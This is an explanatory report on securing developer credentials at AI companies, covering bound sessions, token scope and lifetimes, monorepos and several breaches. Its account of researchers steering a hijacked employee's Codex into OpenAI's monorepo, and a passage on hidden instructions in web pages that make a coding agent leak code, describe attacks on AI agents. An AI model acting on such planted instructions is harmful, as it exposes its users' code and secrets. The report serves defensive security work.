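A bound credential depends on a pair of keys, one private and one public. The device creates both, keeps the private key and sends the public key to the service. The device uses the private key to sign messages, and anyone with only the public key can check a signature but cannot produce one. The service records which public key belongs to the credential and from then on requires fresh signatures as well as the credential.

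Chrome does this for browser sessions with a feature called Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC):

1. The engineer logs in as usual, with her password and second factor.
2. The website asks the browser to bind the session, and the browser creates a key pair. On Windows the private key is in the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip, as Rubery, in *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*, explains.
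3. The website stores the public key with the session and issues a cookie that lasts only a short time, typically minutes.
4. When the cookie is about to expire, the website sends a random challenge. The chip signs it, and the website issues a new cookie.

The short-lived cookie is still a bearer credential, so a thief who copies it can use it until it expires. The binding prevents the thief from renewing it.

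In April, Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) announced in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* that the feature was available to Windows users and would come to macOS later. In May, Google turned it on by default for users of Workspace, its office software. In *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026), Google says only that the feature reduces the risk of session theft if malware is on the device.

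For programs that use tokens, RFC 9449, a 2023 internet standard, adds proof of possession to OAuth, the system behind most connected apps. This method is usually called DPoP. The program creates a key pair and signs a short message when it asks for a token, and the login server ties the token to a fingerprint of the public key. With each later request, the program sends the token and a newly signed proof that covers the address and type of the request, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token. The receiving server checks the signature, compares the key with the one tied to the token, and refuses proofs that are too old. It can also refuse proofs it has already seen. A thief who has only the token cannot make a new proof. But the standard doesn't require special hardware, and a program that stores its private key in a file next to the token gets little protection from malware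 that copies both.

RFC 8705, from 2020, ties the token to the connection instead. When a browser opens a secure website, normally only the site proves its identity with a certificate. With client certificates, the connecting program also has a certificate, and it proves during connection setup that it has the matching private key. The login server ties the token to that certificate's fingerprint, and other servers accept the token only over a connection that uses the same certificate. This suits two companies' servers that are in constant contact. It is awkward for thousands of laptops, because somebody has to issue and renew the certificates, and because many large sites end the secure connection at an outer machine, which must then reliably pass the certificate details to the servers behind it.

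For SSH, an engineer can keep her private key on a small hardware security key and register the public key with the code host. When she connects, the host requires a signature over data unique to that connection, and the hardware key normally signs only after she touches it. A small key file stays on the laptop, but malware that copies it can't use it elsewhere without the hardware.

### What GitHub and Hugging Face accept

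Keeping SSH keys on hardware security keys is the most practical form of binding for engineers who clone code, because GitHub has accepted such keys since 2021. Hugging Face accepts SSH keys for Git. Some smart cards and security chips can also hold an ordinary type of SSH key, which looks the same to the host as one stored in software, so a company can use these devices even with a host that has no special support for hardware keys.

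The tokens are the weak point because, in 2025, both companies' ordinary access tokens were bearer tokens, and neither company appeared to offer RFC 9449 or RFC 8705 for them. Either company may have added support since, so a developer should check the current documentation before relying on either method. Using SSH does not avoid tokens entirely at Hugging Face, because the usual software for downloading models works over the web with a token. Even a Git download that begins over SSH commonly fetches large files with a temporary token.

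DBSC protects a browser session only if the website has built support for it, as VPN Central's *Google Chrome’s Device-Bound Session Credentials Are Now GA to Block Account Takeovers* notes. If a company's employees sign in to GitHub through Google, Google can bind its own session to the laptop, but GitHub then issues a separate cookie. Unless GitHub binds that cookie too, a thief can copy it and use GitHub without signing in through Google.

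### Does binding end token theft?

If a token is bound to a private key, a thief who copies the token can't use it without the key. This fully solves the problem of copied tokens only if the thief can't obtain the key, the thief is working from a different machine, and no ordinary bearer token still gives access to the same code.

Good hardware makes the first of these fairly safe. Security chips and hardware keys never release the private key, and extracting it usually takes physical access and skill. A key in a file or in a program's memory is less safe, as the SSH keys lost in May show.

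Binding a session or token to a key on one machine assumes that the thief is elsewhere. That was true at CircleCI, where the intruder used the engineer's cookie from a remote location. A bound session would have stopped the intruder, or at least forced them to work through the laptop. At TanStack, the attacker's code was running on the machine that had received the OIDC token, so it could have used any binding key there just as the release job would. Malware on a laptop likewise doesn't need to steal the private key if it can send requests through the engineer's browser. Requiring a touch on a hardware key makes this harder, but an engineer who touches hers 40 times a day may not question one more request. One touch may also be enough, since cloning the 5 GB that thieves claimed to have taken from Mistral takes only minutes, and the laptop probably already has copies of some repositories.

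The remaining assumption, that no bearer tokens are left, is the least realistic today. Command-line tools, coding assistants, package registries and pipelines were mostly built to work with bearer tokens. Even if a company binds every browser session, an attacker can still steal its code with one old token left in a script. Malware in a bound session might also create a new bearer token on the engineer's account and copy it elsewhere, unless the platform asks for the second factor again before issuing the token.

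Binding still helps a lot. A thief can copy an unbound credential in a second, then sell it or use it from anywhere for months. To use a bound one, he has to keep malware running on a machine that the company can inspect and shut down, so a stockpile of half a million bound credentials would have little resale value. Malware on that machine can still use the credential, so it makes sense to prevent malware from being installed.

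### Waiting before installing new versions

Most package managers, the programs that download packages, take the newest suitable version unless told otherwise. A release delay makes them ignore any version younger than a set age. Easily noticed malicious versions usually last only hours, so attacks like the one on TanStack depend on victims who install them within that time.

With a 24-hour delay on installing new package versions, a laptop could not have installed the first malicious TanStack versions until 19:20 on 12 May. TanStack had published a security advisory at 21:30 on 11 May. The same delay would have blocked the malicious Mistral packages, which were available for only about three hours.

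The two OpenAI devices that the worm infected lacked such a setting, which would have blocked the download. OpenAI was still rolling it out, having sped up its deployment of such controls after the attack on Axios in March. Adventures in Nodeland, a newsletter for programmers, reports that OpenAI traced that incident partly to a build job with no minimum age for new packages. Both laptops and build pipelines therefore need a delay. GitHub and other platforms have since introduced short delays before new versions install automatically, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *Australian Police Arrest Two Alleged Members of TeamPCP Hacking Group*.

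Security firms scan new versions as they appear, so they can find malware even if everybody else waits to install them. A more serious problem is that the delay also holds back urgent security fixes. A company needs a way to let a particular fix through early, but an attacker who controls a package can call his malicious version an urgent fix, so someone should compare the request with an independent advisory before approving the exception.

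A delay of one or seven days also does not stop malicious code that scanners miss and that stays inactive for two weeks. It would not have protected TanStack itself either, because the malicious code arrived there in a pull request.

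## The scope of a credential

Malware on an engineer's laptop can use even a bound credential, so an AI developer has to expect that thieves will sometimes get working access. The credential's scope determines what they can then take or alter. Scope has four parts: the services that accept the credential, the repositories it opens, whether its holder can write as well as read, and the places it works from.

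Security engineers try to keep all four small by following the principle of least privilege, which means giving each person and program only the access their work needs. Few people object to the principle, but access still tends to grow because nobody complains about access they never use, while an engineer who can't open a repository she needs will complain the same day.

| Part of scope | Narrow example | Broad example | Main controls |
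|---|---|---|---|
| Services | A forum login that works only on the forum | A forum login that also works on ChatGPT | Token audience |
| Repositories | The 15 that a team uses | Every repository in the company | Team membership, fine-grained tokens, resource groups |
| Reading or writing | Read only | Read, change and merge | Token and app permissions, branch rules |
| Place of use | The company's network | Any computer on the internet | Address allow lists |

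### Token audience

A login system can write the name of the intended service, called the audience, into each token. JSON Web Tokens, a common format, have a field for this, and the standard requires a service to reject any token whose audience field names only other services. The protection fails if the login system leaves the field out or lists too many services in it, or if a service doesn't check it.

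A login to an outside site needs to share very little information. When a partner's app accepts ChatGPT logins, OpenAI gives it only the user's name, email address and profile picture. The app does not get the user's conversations, even if she lets it draw on her paid ChatGPT allowance. A thief who broke into such an app could learn who its users are, but the login alone would not let him act as them on ChatGPT. The sign-in tokens on OpenAI's own community forum turned out to grant far more access.

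### From a forum login to OpenAI's code

The forum runs on software from another company, Discourse, and people could sign in to it with their OpenAI accounts. Three researchers from the security startup Hacktron tested it under OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. On 23 July 2026 they found a flaw in the forum software, and they used Anthropic's Claude models to exploit it. According to Mint, which carried a Wall Street Journal report, they had a special version of Claude that Anthropic offers to qualified security practitioners. The $800 price that the security firm ThreatDown found on criminal forums is for illicit access to an account with this kind of Claude access, not for a stolen OpenAI login.

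By 25 July the researchers had access to the forum's server, where they could get users' sign-in tokens. To their surprise, the tokens were also valid on ChatGPT, and some belonged to OpenAI employees. Plumb reports that a separate misconfiguration in OpenAI's SSO system let the researchers take over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had logged in to the forum, and the victims didn't have to click on anything.

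One of those employees had connected Codex to the company's GitHub. Through that account the researchers reached OpenAI's internal monorepo and opened a pull request that would have added their team's name and some links to a documentation file. Nobody accepted the change. The researchers reached the repository less than 72 hours after finding the flaw.

OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the first report and paid the researchers $6,500, according to CNA's *Researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI's internal systems*. The company said it had narrowed the permissions on the forum's sign-in tokens and revoked the affected tokens and sessions. Discourse fixed its own flaw the day it learned of it. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts* dates the codebase access to 25 July, and the researchers relied on Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic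 released on the evening of 23 July. One news outlet dated the intrusion to June, which doesn't fit this evidence.

Accounts of what the researchers read also differ. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI hack*, the researchers told reporters that they had not read or downloaded private source code. Mint reports that they could read files in the monorepo through ChatGPT, and TechRadar's *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours* describes "full repo access". OpenAI said its review of GitHub had found "limited reads" of private-repository metadata and code changes.

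Most of this is consistent if the researchers could have read the code but chose not to. OpenAI's mention of code changes is harder to interpret, because it could refer to the researchers' own edit or to edits by OpenAI's engineers. If it refers to the engineers' edits, the researchers saw at least a little private code. Codex also has to load files before it can edit them, so it may have read material that no person looked at.

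A thief would have had no reason to stop, and people familiar with OpenAI's systems told the Journal that the monorepo holds the company's algorithmic secrets, the methods that make its models faster and more efficient. If the forum's tokens had worked only on the forum, a thief could have done little more than post messages in an employee's name. OpenAI's announced fix addresses that part of the problem, but not how much an employee's Codex account could reach, which would matter again if somebody took over such an account in another way. After this intrusion and the one at Hugging Face, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to defensive work, and that they had found and fixed "a number of serious issues".

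### What GitHub's tokens and apps can open

Someone who steals a user's GitHub token can do only what both the token and the user's account permit. In 2025 GitHub offered two kinds of personal access token, which users create for their scripts and tools.

A classic GitHub token has a few broad permissions that apply to every repository the account can open. The permission for private code, "repo", allows both reading and writing, and it has no read-only version. A script that only downloads one private repository therefore needs a token that can change every repository its owner can change. GitHub's command-line tool asks for the same permission when an engineer logs in through the browser.

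A fine-grained token works with one organisation or one user's repositories. Its creator can limit it to up to 50 chosen repositories and set dozens of permissions separately, for example allowing it to read code but not change it. An organisation's owners can require approval for each fine-grained token and can block classic tokens.

A user's SSH key has no settings that limit its scope, so it gives the user's full access to code over Git. For a server that only needs to fetch one project, GitHub offers deploy keys. These SSH keys open a single repository and are read-only unless an administrator allows writing.

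Connected apps on GitHub also come in two kinds. An OAuth app uses the same broad permissions as a classic token. An owner can limit a GitHub App to selected repositories, and the app has separate permissions for reading and writing. When it acts for a user, it can open only what both it and the user are allowed to open. When it acts in its own name, its token expires after an hour.

Narrowly scoped tokens don't help if the thief steals the engineer's browser session, because the session has all of her account's access. The account's permissions therefore matter most. By default, every member of a GitHub organisation can read every repository in it. An owner can change the default to no access and then grant access to repositories team by team. This is tedious, but it reduces what a thief can reach with any kind of stolen credential.

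### Company-managed accounts and address allow lists

Many engineers use one personal GitHub account for both hobby projects and their job. A token that an engineer made for a hobby project may also give access to her employer's code. Single sign-on (SSO) reduces this risk because an organisation can require her to authorise each classic token or SSH key before it works on company repositories.

A company can go further and create the accounts itself. GitHub calls these Enterprise Managed Users. The employee logs in through the company's login system, and the account can't contribute to projects outside the company or publish code publicly. But AI engineers often contribute to open-source projects, so they need a second account and have to keep switching between the two.

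An address allow list limits where a credential works. The company lists the network addresses of its offices and its VPN (a service that routes remote employees' traffic through the company's network), and GitHub refuses requests for the company's private code from anywhere else. The restriction applies to tokens and SSH keys as well as browser sessions, so a thief with a copied token has to get onto the company's network first. GitHub's standard build machines have no fixed addresses, so the company must run its build pipelines on rented machines with fixed addresses or on its own machines.

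A list of this kind would probably not have stopped Hacktron, because the researchers gave their instructions to Codex, which contacted GitHub from its maker's servers. To let its engineers use a hosted coding assistant, a company has to put the assistant's addresses on the list, and GitHub then can't tell from the address whether the employee or a thief is giving the instructions.

### Token roles and resource groups on Hugging Face

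Hugging Face has three types of access token. A read token can download every private model and dataset that its owner can read, including those of organisations the owner belongs to. A write token can also change the ones its owner has permission to write to. A fine-grained token can be limited to chosen repositories. On paid plans, an organisation's administrators can require fine-grained tokens and review them before they take effect.

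Paid plans also include resource groups, which divide an organisation's repositories among teams. A repository belongs to at most one group, and an administrator gives each group member a role, such as read or write. If 20 people work on an unreleased model, the company can put the model's repository in a group with those 20 members, and a token stolen from anyone else in the company won't open it. Hugging Face has also offered IP address restrictions on its most expensive plan.

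A thief needs only read permission to steal model weights. Both platforms revise their permission options and the plans that include them.

### What one credential opened at Meta

A Meta employee's stolen credential gave access to GitHub repositories containing code for several products. *Attacco a Meta tramite credenziali rubate* (Adnkronos) reports that 99% of the stolen data was business data, mainly code. Meta detected the intrusion some weeks before it began notifying people about the theft on 13 October 2026, the date of Kovacs's report, *Meta Says Hackers Took Code, Personal Data of 1,500 in GitHub Breach* (2026).

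The other 1% was personal data on about 1,500 people, most of them Meta employees in the United States. Cybernews reports that this data was on GitHub by accident, against company policy, and that much of what looked like personal data was synthetic or anonymised test data. Meta offered those affected credit monitoring and is adding controls to catch such uploads.

A percentage means little without the total. If the thieves took 5 GB, 1% would be 50 MB, or about 33 kilobytes for each of the 1,500 people, which is roughly ten pages of plain text. The 99% got less attention because companies have a legal duty to notify people whose data they lose, but usually no such duty when they lose their own code. For an AI developer, the code could easily be a larger loss than the personal data.

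The accident also shows a limit of access rules on a code platform. Administrators decide who may read a repository based on what it is supposed to contain. If someone uploads a staff list to a repository of test software, everyone with access to the software can read the list. Meta has not said whether the employee needed access to all the repositories the thieves opened, so outsiders can't tell how much a narrower scope would have protected.

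### Reported changes to code at SAP

In November 2026, intruders at SAP, the German business software company, may have changed source code as well as read it. *Der Spiegel* broke the story on 26 November after seeing an internal memo. Company sources told the magazine that attackers had stolen employees' authentication tokens and used them to copy and modify code on GitHub, possibly with the help of AI agents, according to Help Net Security's *SAP stays tight-lipped on breach of its GitHub environment* (2026).

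SAP has confirmed much less. It told reporters that it had identified suspicious activity and had found no evidence of unauthorised access to customers' business data. KIberblick's *SAP bestätigt Vorfall in seiner GitHub-Umgebung* (2026) notes that SAP did not name the affected systems, the date of discovery or the attackers. stol.it's *SAP identifiziert verdächtige Aktivitäten* reports that an internal letter, seen in part by the German news agency dpa, named GitHub and told employees to check whether they needed to change their credentials. According to Outlook India's *SAP Cyber Attack*, SAP has not confirmed the token theft or any access to source code.

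SAP's reported response suggests that it took the possibility of altered code seriously. According to the newspaper *Handelsblatt*, the company restricted access to GitHub, stopped automated development processes, replaced the keys it uses to sign its software, and told developers to search their own program archives for suspicious patterns. It would have had less reason to stop those processes if it had been worried only about copying. By 30 November it was still unclear whether any tampered code had reached a released product.

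Altering code can do harm even where copying it does none. Presse Augsburg's *SAP von IT-Sicherheitsvorfall betroffen* mentions that SAP also publishes some of its code openly on GitHub. Anyone may copy that code, but an attacker who can change it might harm everyone who installs it. An AI developer faces a similar risk with the public libraries its customers use, and inside the company a small change to training code could weaken a model without anyone noticing for weeks.

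Platforms have better controls on writing than on reading. If GitHub requires review for every change to the main branch, the official version of the code, a thief can't alter it with one engineer's token alone. But a thief with tokens from two engineers can propose a change as one and approve it as the other, and the tokens in the SAP case reportedly came from more than one employee. A company can also require a cryptographic signature on every change, preferably with a key stored in hardware. But GitHub itself signs changes that people make on its website, so a thief with a stolen browser session may be able to satisfy that rule too.

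### How much narrower access saves

Suppose a company has 450 repositories, the number that thieves said they had copied from Mistral, and someone steals one engineer's token. The thief gets all 450 if every engineer can read everything, but only 15, or 3.3%, if each engineer can read only 15. At an average of 11 MB per repository, that is about 165 MB of code instead of 5 GB.

Worms often collect more than one token from a company. If each engineer's 15 repositories are a random selection from the company's 450, *n* stolen tokens open an average of 450 × (1 − (29/30)ⁿ) different repositories.

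| Stolen tokens | Repositories lost if everyone reads all 450 | Average loss if each engineer reads 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 15 |
| 5 | 450 | 70 |
| 10 | 450 | 129 |
| 50 | 450 | 367 |

If access were random, the thief would need about 68 tokens to get 90% of the repositories. In practice, ten tokens from one team might all open the same 15 repositories, while ten from unrelated teams might open 150.

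Narrowing access helps less if some credentials still open every repository, as those of administrators and backup programs usually do. If one stolen credential in 100 opens all 450 repositories and the rest open 15, the average theft exposes 0.99 × 15 + 0.01 × 450, or about 19, repositories. If one in ten opens them all, the average is 58.5, nearly four times the intended 15. A company that has narrowed its engineers' access should therefore review its service accounts next.

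Narrow access also reduces the number of people whose credentials open any one repository. With 500 engineers who can each read 15 repositories, the average repository has about 17 readers instead of 500. Malware that infects laptops at random is then much less likely to infect a laptop belonging to one of those readers. But a spy who wants a particular repository can find out who works on it, perhaps from their published papers, and target those 17 people. Least privilege therefore protects better against criminals who take whatever they find than against a state seeking a particular repository.

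On 27 December 2022, thieves used stolen employee tokens to download private repositories from the chat company Slack, but did not get its primary codebase, according to SC Media's *Slack's private GitHub code repositories compromised*. Slack's statement doesn't establish why. The tokens may not have given access to it, or Slack may have kept it somewhere else.

### Monorepos and company-wide search

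The calculation assumes that the company keeps its projects in separate repositories. If it puts all 450 in a monorepo, an engineer who needs 15 of them also gets access to the other 435. GitHub's permissions apply to a whole repository, so anyone who can read one folder can read the rest. As Plumb explains, GitHub can require a folder's owners to review changes to it, but this doesn't restrict who can read it.

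OpenAI has worked this way for some time. Willison (2025), in *15th July 2025*, quoted a former employee who described "a giant monorepo", mostly in Python. This lets an engineer change a shared function and every program that uses it in a single pull request, and see straight away whether anything breaks.

Company-wide code search can let employees read code they have no permission to open, even when the repositories are separate. To answer queries quickly, a search service keeps its own index of all the code. If it shows every result to every employee, an engineer who can clone only 15 repositories can still read the other 435 through the search page, and so can anyone who steals her session. A thief can also search for the name of a training method and go directly to the relevant files. The service should check each user's repository permissions before it shows a result, as GitHub's own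 search does, and so should an internal chatbot that answers questions about the code. Even with those checks, the credential used to build the index can usually read everything, so the company has to guard it like an administrator's.

An engineer can combine two Git features to keep less of a repository on her disk. A sparse checkout keeps only selected folders in her working copy, and a partial clone leaves out much of the file content until she needs it. Together they reduce what malware can copy from her disk and save time in a large monorepo, but her credential can still fetch the rest from the server. Git's manual warns that its protocols aren't designed to hide part of a repository from someone who can read the remainder, and advises keeping private data in a separate repository.

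Some other systems do control access by folder or file. Google keeps most of its code in one very large repository, which it manages with its own software. Two of its engineers explained in 2016 that most of the code was open to all users of the system, while files with business-critical algorithms could have tighter limits. Few AI developers would want to build such a system. Buying a product with folder permissions is more realistic, but the company would then have to move its pipelines, review tools and coding assistants off GitHub or connect them to both GitHub and the new product.

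The other option is to split the monorepo, which creates ongoing work. If 40 projects use a shared function, an engineer can change it everywhere in a monorepo with one pull request. With separate repositories, she may need 41, merged in the right order to avoid breaking anything. Teams can reduce this work by publishing the shared code as an internal package with numbered versions, but then some projects stay on old versions for months. Python packages also normally contain the source code, so they don't hide much. To let other teams use a secret method without reading it, the company has to run it as a service on its network.

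When a company splits a sensitive folder off from its monorepo, the old versions remain in the monorepo's history, and so in every clone. To remove them, the company has to rewrite the history and ask every engineer to make a new clone. Even then, copies may survive on laptops and in backups.

For most AI developers, the best compromise is probably to keep ordinary product code in the monorepo and move out the few projects whose theft would do the most harm, such as unpublished training methods. If 10 of the 450 projects hold most of the value and 40 of the 500 engineers work on them, a credential stolen from a random engineer has an 8% chance of giving access to any of the ten. The other 460 engineers can work much as before. Someone still has to choose which projects to move and review the choice regularly, because an experiment that looks minor in March may be the company's most valuable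 project by June.

### What scope coding agents should have

A coding agent often works with the access of the employee who connected it, so it should count as another holder of her credentials. The security company BeyondTrust found a flaw in Codex that exposed the user's own GitHub token, which Codex used to log in to GitHub (*How Command Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Leads to GitHub Token Compromise*). OpenAI fixed the flaw and limited the token's scope and lifetime while Codex sets up a task, according to TechRadar's *Security experts discover critical flaw in OpenAI's Codex*. Hiding the token better would not have stopped Hacktron's researchers, because they controlled the employee's account and could tell Codex what to do without extracting the token.

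Erik Avakian, a former chief information security officer for the state of Pennsylvania, told Plumb that companies should examine the credential before the agent. He said they should find out whose identity the agent uses, which repositories it can read and change, and whether it can edit workflows or access secrets and other systems. He recommends giving agents their own accounts where possible, with short-lived credentials and only the repository permissions they need.

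One reason to let agents read widely is that an agent that can see how the whole codebase uses a function is less likely to break something when it changes that function. But this access adds risk even though the employee can already read all the code, because an agent can search a large codebase much faster than a person, which also helps a thief who takes it over. An agent may also read bug reports and web pages written by strangers, who can hide instructions in them that the agent then follows. If the agent can read every project and also send data to the internet, those instructions could cause a leak without anybody stealing a credential.

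It therefore makes sense to set an agent's scope by the task. To fix a bug in the billing system, an agent needs to read the billing repository and perhaps two shared libraries, and to write to a new branch. It doesn't need to approve or merge its own work, change the pipeline's workflows or open the employee's email. If the agent needs another repository, the employee can add it. Teams can keep such requests rare by preparing a standard set of repositories for each kind of work.

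GitHub can enforce most of this when projects have separate repositories. In a monorepo, the company can copy only the necessary folders, without their history, into an isolated environment for the agent and keep the GitHub token outside it. An intermediary program holds the token and sends the agent's changes to one agreed branch. Anthropic described a similar intermediary for the web version of Claude Code in 2025, but it restricts where the agent can send changes, not which folders it can read. Copying only some folders would also have limited what an intruder like Hacktron could reach through Codex, if the employee's account could not add folders without a second check.

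## The lifetime and revocation of a credential

A stolen token that gives access to only 15 repositories can still do a lot of harm if it works for a year. The thief can come back every week for new code, or wait until the company has stopped looking for him. Protection therefore also depends on how soon the credential stops working, which can happen in five ways.

| How access ends | What happens | What may still work afterwards |
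|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The credential stops working at a time the service set when it issued it | Other credentials the thief got with it |
| Revocation | Somebody cancels the credential early | Other credentials from the same laptop |
| Rotation | Somebody issues a replacement and cancels the old credential | The old credential, if nobody cancels it |
| Session timeout | The service ends a login after a period without activity, or after a fixed maximum | Tokens created during the session |
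| Removal of a departed employee | The company takes away the account's access | Shared passwords, deploy keys and copies already made |

When rotating a key, engineers often install the new one without revoking the old one, because the job looks finished once the program runs with the new key. The old key still works until somebody revokes it.

The usable window is the time from the theft to the earliest event that ends the stolen credential's access. Suppose malware copies a 30-day token with 16 days left at 10:00 on a Monday. If the security team revokes it at 15:00 on Wednesday, the usable window is 53 hours. An inactivity timeout may never end the access, because the service counts the thief's requests as activity. The thief may also use the token to get other credentials, as the intruder at CircleCI did, and each of those has its own window.

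### Why a refresh token can undo a short lifetime

Many connected apps hold two credentials. The app sends an access token with its everyday requests, and when that token expires, the app exchanges a refresh token for a new access token. According to an older copy of GitHub's documentation hosted on DagsHub, a platform for machine-learning projects, the access token that a GitHub App uses on a user's behalf lasts 8 hours and the refresh token lasts six months. Each exchange also produces a new refresh token that lasts another six months.

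A thief who copies only the access token has access for at most 8 hours. If he also gets the refresh token and can use it, he can keep his access indefinitely by exchanging it for new tokens at least once every six months. For many apps, GitHub also requires the app's secret for this exchange, so this threat comes mostly from thieves who break into the app maker's servers.

Refresh tokens of this kind work only once. If the thief makes the exchange first, the real app's next attempt fails and the employee has to log in again, which she will probably assume is a glitch. RFC 9700, the 2025 security guidance for OAuth, describes a better response, in which the service treats a second use of the same refresh token as a sign of theft and also cancels the newer tokens. The service can't tell which of the two users is the thief, so both lose access, but the owner can log in again.

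When an AI developer reviews a coding assistant, the maker's answer that "tokens last eight hours" is of little use unless the maker also says how long refresh tokens last.

### Lifetimes on GitHub, npm and Hugging Face

Some of the limits below, including those for npm and Hugging Face, are current as of late 2025, and the platforms revise them often.

| Credential | When it expires | What else can end or extend it |
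|---|---|---|
| GitHub classic personal token | On a date the user picks, or never | GitHub revokes it after a year without use |
| GitHub fine-grained personal token | On a date the user picks; organisations by default allow at most 366 days | GitHub revokes it after a year without use |
| GitHub OAuth app token, including the command-line tool's | No fixed date | GitHub revokes it after a year without use |
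| GitHub App token, acting for a user | 8 hours, if the app uses expiring tokens | The refresh token extends access by six months at a time |
| GitHub App token, acting in the app's own name | 1 hour | The app can request another with its private key |
| GitHub Actions build token | When the job ends, and after 24 hours at most | Each job gets a new one |
| SSH key on GitHub | No fixed date | GitHub deletes it after a year without use |
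| npm token that can publish | 7 days by default, 90 days at most | The user can revoke it |
| npm login session | 2 hours | The user can log in again |
| Hugging Face access token | No fixed date | The user can revoke it |

The rule that revokes a token after a year without use clears out forgotten tokens but does little against a thief, because his own use of the token restarts the year. GitHub also automatically revokes any of its own valid tokens that somebody pushes to a public repository, which is more useful.

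Since 2025, GitHub has also let anyone who finds a leaked token submit it to a revocation service without logging in. GitHub then cancels the token, records this in the owner's log and emails the owner (GitHub, 2025). In March 2026 it extended the service from personal tokens to those of connected apps, including refresh tokens (GitHub, 2026). The service is hard to abuse because it requires the token itself, and anyone who has that could do far more harm than cancelling it. It accepts 1,000 tokens per request and 60 requests an hour, so a police force that seized half a million GitHub tokens could cancel them all in under nine hours.

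In August 2026, GitHub announced a way for administrators to revoke credentials by type, according to the consultancy Private DevOps. The firm recommends a one-page emergency plan that lists who can revoke tokens, which types of token the organisation has and whom to tell.

In April 2026, GitHub (2026) also began replacing the one-hour tokens that apps use in their own name with "stateless" tokens. A service can generally check a stateless token from its contents without looking it up in a database. This makes early revocation harder, because the service has to keep a separate list of cancelled tokens, but the difficulty matters little when a token lasts only an hour. The new tokens are no longer exactly 40 characters long, so a company that searches its files for leaked tokens by length will need to update the search.

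### The CrowdSec case

CrowdSec is a French security company whose free software detects attacks on servers. In May 2026 an engineer who was leaving the company asked to keep his GitHub access a little longer to finish some work. The company agreed but closed his other accounts. The TanStack attack of 11 May reached his laptop, and malware stole his credentials. TechTarget's *CrowdSec breach exposes security blind spots in developer access* (2026) describes the laptop as a personal one.

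On 22 May, between 05:52 and 06:01 UTC, somebody used his account to copy about 170 private repositories, roughly one every three seconds. CrowdSec removed the account from its GitHub organisation on 25 May as part of his departure, but didn't learn of the theft until 16 September, 117 days after the copying, when the code appeared on an online forum.

CrowdSec (2026) published a first statement the next day, which said that no names or customer data had leaked and that the leak had been exploitable only briefly in May. Its fuller findings a day later were worse. According to The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026), the archive contained the email addresses of 83 users, details of 51 potential investors from 2020, and one working credential, which could post messages to a single topic on an Amazon notification service. Somebody had tried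 to use the credential on 17 August, 87 days after the copying and a month before CrowdSec knew of the leak, but failed because its scope was so narrow.

The thief had used an OAuth token. By September the token no longer existed and the logs CrowdSec could check had no record of it, so the company needed GitHub's support staff to trace its history. CrowdSec also checked its developers' machines and found them clean. It is unclear whether that check included the departed engineer's laptop, but a check of company machines could easily miss a personal one.

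### What would have stopped the copying

Nobody has published the time of the theft. The first malicious TanStack versions appeared at 19:20 UTC on 11 May, so the thief could have held the token for up to 250 hours, or about ten and a half days, before the copying began. But the worm also spread through other packages and may have infected the laptop later.

Let *L* be the token's lifetime and *D* the time between its theft and its first use. If the theft came at a random point in the token's life, the chance that the token expired before the thief used it is *D*/*L*, or 100% if *D* is longer than *L*. For three possible times of theft, this gives:

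| Token lifetime | Stolen on 11 May at 19:20 | Stolen one day before the copying | Stolen 30 minutes before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| 7 days | 100% | 14% | 0.3% |
| 30 days | 35% | 3% | less than 0.1% |
| 90 days | 12% | 1% | less than 0.1% |

The theft seems most likely to have happened early, since the malicious TanStack versions were soon withdrawn. In that case, a one-week token lifetime would have been short enough, but the 90 days that many companies use would probably have been too long. This assumes that the thief had no refresh token and that the malware did not stay on the laptop to collect the new tokens the engineer would have needed as he kept working.

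Whatever the token's lifetime, removing him from the GitHub organisation on his last day would have prevented the copying. So would revoking all his tokens after TanStack's public warning on the evening of 11 May, if the theft had already happened by then.

Jen Waltz, who runs a security services firm, told TechTarget that such an extension is the most common favour in engineering and that companies should grant it with an end date that the platform enforces. She also wants the access limited to specific repositories, read-only where possible, and assigned to a named person. The limit on repositories might have mattered most here. An end date of 25 May would have seemed generous but reasonable, and it would have come three days too late. If the token's owner had needed only two repositories and his access had been limited to them, a thief with the token could have copied two instead of 170.

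When someone leaves, Waltz also advises companies to revoke that person's tokens, keys and sessions one by one and to remove the account last. She is right that closing someone's company login often leaves the tokens working. On GitHub, though, it makes sense to remove the person from the organisation first, because that single step stops all their personal tokens and SSH keys from accessing the company's private code. An administrator can then look for credentials that don't depend on the account, such as deploy keys the person created, publishing tokens they could read, and passwords their team shared.

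### The LiteLLM master key

LiteLLM knew that its master key was public, whereas CrowdSec didn't know that a thief had its engineer's token. On 27 May somebody put a configuration file containing LiteLLM's key into a public repository. The key gave access to LiteLLM's Agent Platform, a tool for running coding agents. Staff soon noticed the mistake, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key, and its leak led to a malicious release in October 2026.

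GitHub would have automatically cancelled any GitHub token in the file, but the master key belonged to LiteLLM's own tool, so only LiteLLM could cancel it. The key still worked 136 days later. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the Agent Platform and take the GitHub token that agents there used to submit pull requests. According to The Hacker News, that token came from GitHub's command-line tool and belonged to the organisation's owner, so it gave access to every repository. Within minutes the attacker had used the build pipeline to steal similar tokens from two engineers.

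The attacker then waited more than ten days. LiteLLM normally required approval for each release from a special account locked to a device in its office. That week it had relaxed the rule to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could release a version together. On 21 October he started a release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's.

The malicious version of LiteLLM was available on PyPI for about 100 minutes, and users downloaded it roughly 49,000 times, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). About four and a half hours later, the attacker was testing Amazon keys stolen from victims to see which AI models they gave access to.

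Even with a 90-day lifetime, the master key would have expired by 25 August, more than six weeks before the first known use. Shortening only the lifetimes of the engineers' tokens would have helped less, because the attacker could have gone back through the Agent Platform to steal new ones.

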